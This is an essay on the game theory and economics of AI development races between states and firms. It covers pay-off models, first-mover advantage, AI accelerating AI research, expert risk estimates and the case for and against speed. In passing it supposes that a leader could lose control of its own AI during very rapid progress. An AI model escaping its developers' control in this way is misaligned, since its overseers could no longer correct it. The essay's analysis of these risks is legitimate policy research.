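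A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a disaster. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is the model's parameter for technological uncertainty. A state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, W is 1 (so that a safe defeat is worth nothing) and σ is 0.1. If only one of them races, it multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5, which raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent. The table shows what a state can expect.

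| The state's choice and its rival's | Wins safely | Disaster | Pay-off if C is 1 | Pay-off if C is 3 | Pay-off if C is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to the state's chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of disaster. Racing is therefore the better choice unless C is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the chance of disaster by only 2.7 points. Pausing is then the better choice only if C is above about 8.9.

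When C is 1, both states race, in a prisoner's dilemma that Roussel and colleagues class as Preemption. When C is 3, each state does best by doing what the other does, and the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races (a pay-off of −1.04, against −1.08 for racing), so both pause. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Safe Harmony.

The model by Abraham and colleagues can never produce that last result, because in that model a country's caution makes nobody safer once its rival races. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, danger depends on who wins. The state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of coming first, and there is no disaster if it does. That chance is the only benefit of pausing alone, which is why C has to be so large before pausing is worth the sacrifice.

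C measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat, on a scale where the gap between defeat and victory is 1. A government that thinks subjection is as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and will race, as the United States did in Katzke and Futerman's example. Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint holds only if states do not want to dominate. Roussel and colleagues' argument holds even if states do want to, provided they regard a disaster as much worse than losing.

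Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for C drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 has an even larger effect, lowering them to about 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures how much the result depends on luck, and the more luck matters, the less a state can improve its odds by hurrying. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in their equations somebody always builds it.

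These thresholds also rest on the optimistic assumption that a pause removes all danger. If a state that paused still faced a 5 per cent chance of disaster on winning, and racing brought the same increase in speed, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account from the KU Leuven group, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today as a separate question.

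### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Unequal states can reach a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If Δ is 0.2, with σ still at 0.1 and W at 1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 per cent if both pause to 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses.

If C is 3, the laggard can expect 0.12 from pausing alongside the leader and 0.15 from racing, so it races. The leader knows this and still pauses, because it can expect 0.45 by pausing and 0.30 by racing. The leader pauses while the laggard races whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both race when C is below that range.

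Once C exceeds 3.6, both sides pause without having to trust each other, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. Evenly matched rivals are certain to pause only when C exceeds 8.9. A gap in capability can therefore undermine a mutual pause or secure it, depending on how much both sides fear a disaster.

An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both superpowers can then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance of power. Roussel and colleagues, however, find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. In their model, the gap between two states does not affect the total benefit of moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is 1.05 if C is 3 and W is 1. The gap affects only how the states divide that benefit and whether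 either would break the truce.

The division may be the harder problem. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Roussel and colleagues' equations suggest that a fairly small concession could also work. If the runner-up could count on an eighth of what the winner gets, W would fall to 0.875, and the laggard in the example with a C of 3 would narrowly prefer to pause. But the laggard would have to believe that a country with superintelligence would keep its promise to share.

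### Governments that doubt the danger

Governments act on what they believe C to be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived value is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on the risks of frontier AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government AI safety institutes that followed.

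Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since reversed. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how the US government stopped treating frontier AI as a shared risk and began promoting it as a strategic export. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed international oversight. Two years earlier, each country had taken the other's position. Since belief in a shared danger can change this quickly, a truce that depended on it might not last beyond an election.

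Katzke and Futerman offer no reason for restraint to a government that sees AI as an important but ordinary industry. Such a government expects neither victory nor extinction, so it does not need to weigh one against the other. It will keep developing AI for the usual commercial and military reasons, and a rival that does fear disaster may then feel compelled to keep up.

### Firms that stop when their rivals stop

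The heads of two leading AI companies have described their own position in terms close to a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei also preferred that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

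Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far two profit-seeking firms would go without an agreement. In their model, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and cannot restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms stop, and they keep earning.

At every moment, a firm compares the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, with the percentage rate at which its profit would grow if it continued while its rival stood still. If profit would grow by 10 per cent a year, the firm does better to continue when the hazard is 4 per cent a year and to stop when it is 12 per cent.

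Suppose two firms divide a market of fixed size in proportion to the quality of their AI. Quality improves at 20 per cent a year, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points with each year of progress. If the firms are level and one goes on alone, its profit grows at a rate of 10 per cent a year, which is half the rate of improvement because the firm already has half the market. The hazard reaches 10 per cent after five years.

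If one firm stops after five years, the other has its best chance to take customers by continuing, because its rival is no longer advancing. But the hazard is already as large as the gain and will only grow, so the second firm stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows it won't fall behind by stopping. Neither firm will therefore continue beyond five years. If one stopped after four years instead, its rival would continue for about eight more months.

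Fudenberg and Koh also show that there is a limit to how early the frontier can stop. A firm has the least reason to continue when its rival has made no progress, because the firm already holds most of the market. In the example, it would then stop after about 3.4 years. A firm has more to gain from continuing if its rival has made progress, so in every equilibrium the frontier stops after between 3.4 and five years.

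This is much better than an endless race, but still far from what the two firms would choose together. In a market of fixed size, they gain nothing as a pair by advancing and would do best to stop at the start. Instead they accept an 11 to 22 per cent chance of disaster. Even this result assumes that each firm sees at once that the other has stopped and knows that the other is rational. If either condition fails, both may race until disaster occurs.

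### Slowing to the pace of safety research

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can only stop for good, and safety never improves. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms change speed at any time, and safety advances at a steady rate below their top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows.

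When both firms are level with safety, they can keep pace with it and run no risk, or race ahead and earn more until a disaster happens. If profits grow by 6 per cent a year when both race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, keeping pace with safety yields growth of 3 per cent. Both firms then prefer to keep pace if the hazard from racing exceeds the 3 per cent growth they give up. Because the hazard may rise during the race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would be equally costly to the firms.

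If the effective hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is in an intermediate range, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. But if both expect restraint, a firm gains little by sprinting ahead, because its rival races to catch up and both then wait for safety. A firm gains more if it can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

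When the danger is great enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leading firm controls how far the frontier moves beyond safety, so it does better to wait for safety to catch up, even while its rival races to close the gap. A firm that pauses may therefore cause its rival to slow down as well, because once the rival takes the lead, it has reason to wait for the sake of its own survival.

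Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make restraint easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Neither firm can speed up safety research in their model, so they leave open whether firms would pay for more of it.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far their systems are already ahead of safety. The systems stay dangerous during a pause, so the larger the gap, the longer the firms must face the danger before safety catches up. Two evenly matched firms will pause if the gap is small but keep racing if it is large, even in the equilibrium that otherwise sustains restraint.

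## How much more first place pays than second

In almost every model above, a larger first-mover advantage gives a player more reason to race. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model where racing improves a country's odds of coming first by 20 percentage points and the shared loss is 10, racing is dominant if first place is worth over 50 more than second. If the difference is smaller, the game is a stag hunt. Estimates of the real difference vary widely. Some people think the first country to build AGI could rule all the others, while others think the runner-up would have a nearly equal system within months.

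### The case that first place is worth little

A race needs a finishing line, and Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has none. The leader gets a temporary advantage while its rival keeps working. It could make that advantage permanent only by conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Anyone who counts lasting dominance as part of the first prize should therefore subtract what the leader would lose through the war or threat needed to secure it.

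Arbel and Tokson also point out that AI developers' knowledge leaks to their rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same. Developers also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

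A leading developer would not necessarily keep its customers either. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which protects whichever network grew first, but AI models show little of this effect. Many customers switch between models according to price and convenience. Some prefer a cheap or fast model to the most capable one, which helps Chinese developers, who have had to economise on chips. Arbel and Tokson admit that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether some company will find a way to keep its customers.

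Governments care about power as well as customers. Many who want to race believe that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough. They argue that AI improves in steps, and that no single step has to be decisive. For example, a country whose AI has reached level 30 might overpower a country at level 15 but not one at level 29.

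The winner would need a long lead, which is hard to get. Each advance at the frontier may take more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can learn from the leader's models. A rival state could also steal those models. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means withstanding the best-resourced states. A state falling far behind might turn to sabotage. If progress became extremely fast, the leader could lose control of its own AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

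The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, makes a country powerful by spreading throughout its economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this to the wider spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing in the United States.

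Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe for the military version of this argument. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help make them. But the historical evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to install and use. An AI that could do engineers' work might spread much faster, at least until a shortage of factories slowed it down.

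Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their conclusion with a simple game. At first, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the pay-off from mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, and the pay-off from racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but a country with these pay-offs still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, and even a small benefit would break the tie and turn the game into a stag hunt.

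### How AI research could make a lead last

All these arguments assume that a follower can stay close. A follower might fall behind if AI does the research, because the company with the best AI would then improve its AI the fastest. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that chips and electricity will limit progress, and that a rival will catch up soon after its own AI begins to improve itself. Whether they are right depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

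Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. When the AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling also takes more research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is twice as long if r is 0.5, just as long if r is 1, and about 0.7 times as long if r is 2.

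The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's AI is than the follower's, assuming the first doubling takes six months and the follower starts on the same path six months later.

| Returns to research (r) | 6 months after the leader starts | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 11.7 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. If returns are weak, those six months soon matter very little, as Arbel and Tokson expect. If returns are strong, the follower's self-improvement doesn't close the gap, because the leader has moved much further in the meantime. Growth like that in the bottom row cannot go on for long, since the formula reaches infinity after about 20 months. Once some physical limit stopped the leader, the follower would reach the same limit six months later. To keep its advantage, the leader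 must therefore use those six months to do something the follower cannot undo.

Limited computing power could prevent the gap from opening at all, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which experiments and labour matter equally, so doubling the speed of research with the same chips takes four times the labour. If the number of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. Even the bottom row of the table would then show a constant ratio of 2.

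A rival that can copy everything within four months is never more than four months behind, but the value of a four-month lead depends on how fast the leader is moving. If AI progress became six times as fast, four months would contain as much progress as two years did before.

Copying may also become harder. DeepSeek could learn from o1 because OpenAI had released it. A company that kept its best AI for its own research would give rivals no outputs to train on and no proof that a method worked. A rival government could still steal the model, but it would need chips to run it. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. China could therefore run far fewer copies of a stolen model than the United States could, though each American company has only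 part of the country's computing power.

Arbel and Tokson themselves name an exception, the machines that print advanced chips. The leader in that technology has stayed ahead for decades because making the machines takes factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. The more AI progress depends on chips, the more it resembles this exception.

### How far AI already speeds up research

The best evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewed data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old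 pace, depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. The researchers tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

Cotra estimates how much research labour a doubled pace of progress implies. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power, which AI has not sped up, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, she puts the present figure at about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally estimate about twelve. Cotra thinks the company probably could not have sped up this much by hiring any number of people, so a rival without comparable AI could not catch up just by hiring.

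The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, some company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. They also think China would probably be able to steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. The forecast therefore supports the view that a few months could soon matter enormously, but it also suggests that the leader probably couldn't keep its lead to itself.

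Several of their methods simply extend recent trends, and a trend that began within the past year may not continue. The findings also come from one company and rest largely on tasks with clear answers. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met the standard it expects of an employee. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

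Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't know but could copy if they read about them.

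### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro for first place, with 161 points to 160. It was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

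OpenAI then retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra. By late October, GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

Which company leads also depends on the task. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a test of commercially valuable work but found it poor at software engineering. Because several companies can each be first at something,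 a company loses less by being second overall.

These scores allow a rough test of whether faster research has produced a lasting lead. Between June and November 2026 Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points, about twice the pace of 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI had continued at the old pace, it would have gained about 6 points and fallen about 7 points further behind Anthropic. Instead it gained about as much as Anthropic. Either OpenAI's research has sped up too, or the company learns from its rivals quickly enough to make up the difference. Epoch AI adjusts its scores over time, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a 7-point change would have been much larger than that.

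Companies further back have also kept up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough estimate of how far behind China is, although Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released. A four-month lag is now a larger difference in ability than it used to be, because gaining 8 points at the pace of 2024 and 2025 would have taken more than six months.

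The short leads of the past are strong evidence against the claim that a company a few months ahead today has already won. They are weaker evidence about whether a lead would last once AI does nearly all the research, because no company has reached that stage. The index also compares mostly released models, so if one company's internal AI moved far ahead, the public scores might not show it until the company released a new model.

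### What customers pay for

Commercial results test the claim that the best model takes the market. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with five times its revenue within two years. Anthropic grew this fast even though, for more than a year before June 2026, it had not led Epoch AI's index. Coming second in general ability did not prevent it from winning customers. But it may have been first at the tasks those customers paid for, such as programming. If so, its growth would show that first place is valuable within one part of the market.

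A company's market share at one moment reveals less than such changes do, because a large share may come from an early start, a better product or a lower price. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, finds that a few companies dominate both the supply of AI models and the chips and data centres behind them. The paper concludes that it is very uncertain how far cheap, "good enough" models will take over. If they take over most of the market, the company with the best model will earn much less from its lead.

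Chip makers have already earned a great deal from AI, but CNAS considers it an open question how the companies that make the models will become profitable. The profits those companies are competing for are therefore still mostly forecasts.

### Second place for a firm and for a state

Coming second could ruin an AI developer, because developers commit money to data centres before they know what their models will earn, and they must pay even if customers go elsewhere. A company with heavy commitments might not survive a year in which customers moved to a rival, even if its own model were only a few months behind. The first-mover advantage can therefore be large for companies even when their products differ little.

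A government that falls behind has more ways to cope than a company does. It can buy AI from the leader, copy it, or regulate what foreign companies sell in its territory, and it will not go bankrupt because another country's model is better. The American government loses little if OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, since it can buy from either. Two American companies may therefore race desperately against each other even though it makes almost no difference to their country which one wins. But CNAS warns that a government could lose power over a company that became too big to fail, so governments have some reason to prefer several strong competitors to a single winner.

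For the United States or China, the worst result of coming second would be subjection by force. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. If he is right, whichever country came second could still deter the other from subjugating it. A country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally would not have this protection, and the leader could still use trade or control of essential technology to get its way.

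Governments can also change how much the runner-up gets. CNAS recommends that the United States use export controls to limit China's ability to develop and use frontier AI, and encourage other countries to buy American products. Such controls may slow Chinese developers, but they also make relying on the leader less attractive to China, which gives it more reason to build its own AI. Better security against theft keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it has a similar drawback because it also leaves the runner-up with less. Complete and immediate publication, which ended the contest between companies in Gan's model, would leave the runner-up with more.

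### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause, a pledge to share any enormous profit, directly narrows the gap between the pay-offs for first and second place. In the earlier example, nobody knew who was ahead. Bova and colleagues also ask whether a competitor known to be ahead would sign such a pledge.

In their model, the follower can try to overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the leader values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. Without a clause, its safety level and its expected pay-off are both 0.2. If a clause commits both firms to give 87 per cent of the prize to good causes, the follower has so much less reason to overtake that the leader can be completely safe, and the leader's expected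 pay-off rises to 0.65.

With a lead of 0.8, a pledge of 29 per cent is enough for complete safety, but the leader's pay-off rises only from 0.8 to 0.88. If the leader valued a donated dollar at 40 cents instead of 60, it would still sign with the small lead but refuse with the large one. A leader that is far ahead is fairly safe already and has less to gain from sharing. Late 2026, when the leading companies are nearly tied, is therefore a better time to negotiate than a year in which one of them is far ahead.

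Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up its profits alone. They also find that a firm that signed early would usually prefer to keep the clause than have none, though a clear leader would want to pledge less. The model assumes that the winner can share the prize. This is true of profits, but a company that wanted to decide how the world uses AI could donate money and still keep most of what it wanted.

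### What evidence would settle the question

If several developers gave evaluators the access that METR had at Anthropic, the evaluators could compare the companies' internal models and see whether the gap between them grew as research sped up. They could also measure whether AI researchers working on a fixed set of chips took more or less time to achieve each doubling of efficiency than the one before. If the doublings kept getting faster and rivals could not copy the results, the evidence would favour those who expect a lasting lead. If each doubling took longer, or if rivals soon matched methods that a company had never released, the evidence would favour Arbel and Tokson.

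It would help companies to know how many customers stay with the first firm to offer a new ability after a cheaper rival matches it. Governments will find it harder to learn what they need to know, because a benchmark can show that one country's AI is better at finding flaws in software or designing drones, but not whether the other country's defences would fail in a war. Governments may have to decide how much to fear coming second before anyone has good evidence of what that would be like.

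## Whether speed raises the danger, and who bears it

The choice between racing and restraint depends as much on the shared danger as on the prize, but a player counts only the losses it cares about. Two people can therefore agree on what first place is worth and still disagree about whether to race. One may think that a disaster is unlikely, that a slower race would be just as dangerous, or that somebody else would suffer the harm.

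### What experts think the danger is

One of the largest surveys of AI researchers dates from 2023. It had 2,778 participants, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large figures. The survey also asked about such disasters in other words. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

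Answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

Some prominent figures in the field give estimates well above the researchers' median. Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20 per cent for a catastrophic outcome in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects both statements. These outcomes are broader than extinction, so the figures should be somewhat higher than estimates for extinction alone.

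Language models' estimates vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 per cent across 241 models, with nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But the models were trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

Experts think a smaller disaster is far more likely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) between May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent.

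None of these figures measures how much danger racing adds. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent at any speed has no safety reason to want a slower race. The AI Futures Project, however, puts the chance of disaster at 75 per cent at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both figures are the judgements of one small group.

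### Danger from each step and danger from each month

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard to explain when delay helps. Step hazard comes from training each new and stronger model, since nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave, and it adds up with each advance. State hazard adds up with each month that a risky model is in use.

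A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Going more slowly spreads the same steps over more months, which reduces the step hazard in any one month but doesn't by itself make any step safer. It also exposes people to each risky model for longer. So delay lowers the total danger only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime.

Suppose reaching some level of AI takes ten steps. Each step adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, H, and each month adds 0.01. The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). At one step a month, H is 0.3 and the probability is 26 per cent. At half that speed, the extra ten months raise H to 0.4 and the probability to 33 per cent. The comparison changes if safety research steadily reduces the hazard from each step and each month.

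| Time in which safety research halves the danger | Chance of disaster at one step a month | Chance of disaster at one step every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 26% | 33% |
| 10 months | 19% | 19% |
| 5 months | 15% | 13% |
| 2.5 months | 10% | 7% |

In this example, slowing down helps only if research halves the danger in less than ten months.

The same balance determines the value of delay in Gan's model of three racing companies. At their racing pace, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. If the full-speed race takes nine months instead of 18, the increase from exposure becomes 0.064, since the same danger is spread over half the time. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the companies.

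Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan shows how much this matters to a regulator. A regulator might want to cap the monthly hazard at about 1 per cent and delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57. At the productivity he assumes, this would take about 17 months even if a company spent all its computing power on safety. The limit on delay allows 30 months of development in all, so the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

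Growing computing power reduces the losses from the delay. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year, the company can spend that year on safety and then repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan fulfils both promises, the chance of disaster is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

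### The case that speed makes the world safer

Stopping technological progress would also be risky, because dangerous technologies already exist. If the chance of a catastrophe stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) bases an argument for faster progress on this continuing risk.

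In their simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. The total danger is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it never raises the total, though it may raise the danger next year. If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it eventually becomes safe, faster progress gets people there sooner.

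Their second argument is that people give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer, because another holiday or a larger house matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Danger may therefore rise at first and later fall, and growth brings the fall sooner. The effect can be small. In one of their examples, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 per cent.

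The argument supports technological progress in general much better than it supports an AI race, because it assumes that everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and a catastrophe that people might have avoided becomes certain. Racing is closer to this example, since it means gaining speed by giving up precautions.

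Their result is also less clear for step hazard. Speed adds danger if two experiments are more dangerous at the same time than one after the other, but not if the timing makes no difference. AI developers who hurry have less time to learn from one model before they train the next, which suggests that speed adds danger. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. But in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that faster growth raises the danger from experiments if that danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

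### When the benefits of speed justify the risk

Someone can accept that haste is dangerous and still want to hurry, because delay has drawbacks too. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Jones's working paper (2023) gives the figures.

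With a risk aversion of 2, a standard assumption, a future without AI is worth 325 on the model's scale. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the future is worth about 342. Taking a risk p of extinction is worthwhile if (1 − p) × 342 is greater than 325, so p must be below 4.9 per cent. Growth five times as fast adds only 5 per cent to the value, because people who are already rich gain little from more wealth.

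If AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. If extra consumption loses its value much more slowly, society should accept a risk of about 35 per cent for the growth alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a planner with risk aversion above 1 should accept very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

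Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If p is the risk that building it kills them, building it raises their life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when p is below about 97 per cent.

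Both calculations compare building AI with never building it, but rivals in a race mostly choose between building it sooner and building it later. Bostrom's view of that choice is more moderate. He finds that the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers should learn fastest once they can study the actual system. The longest waits make sense when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, there is usually little point in waiting.

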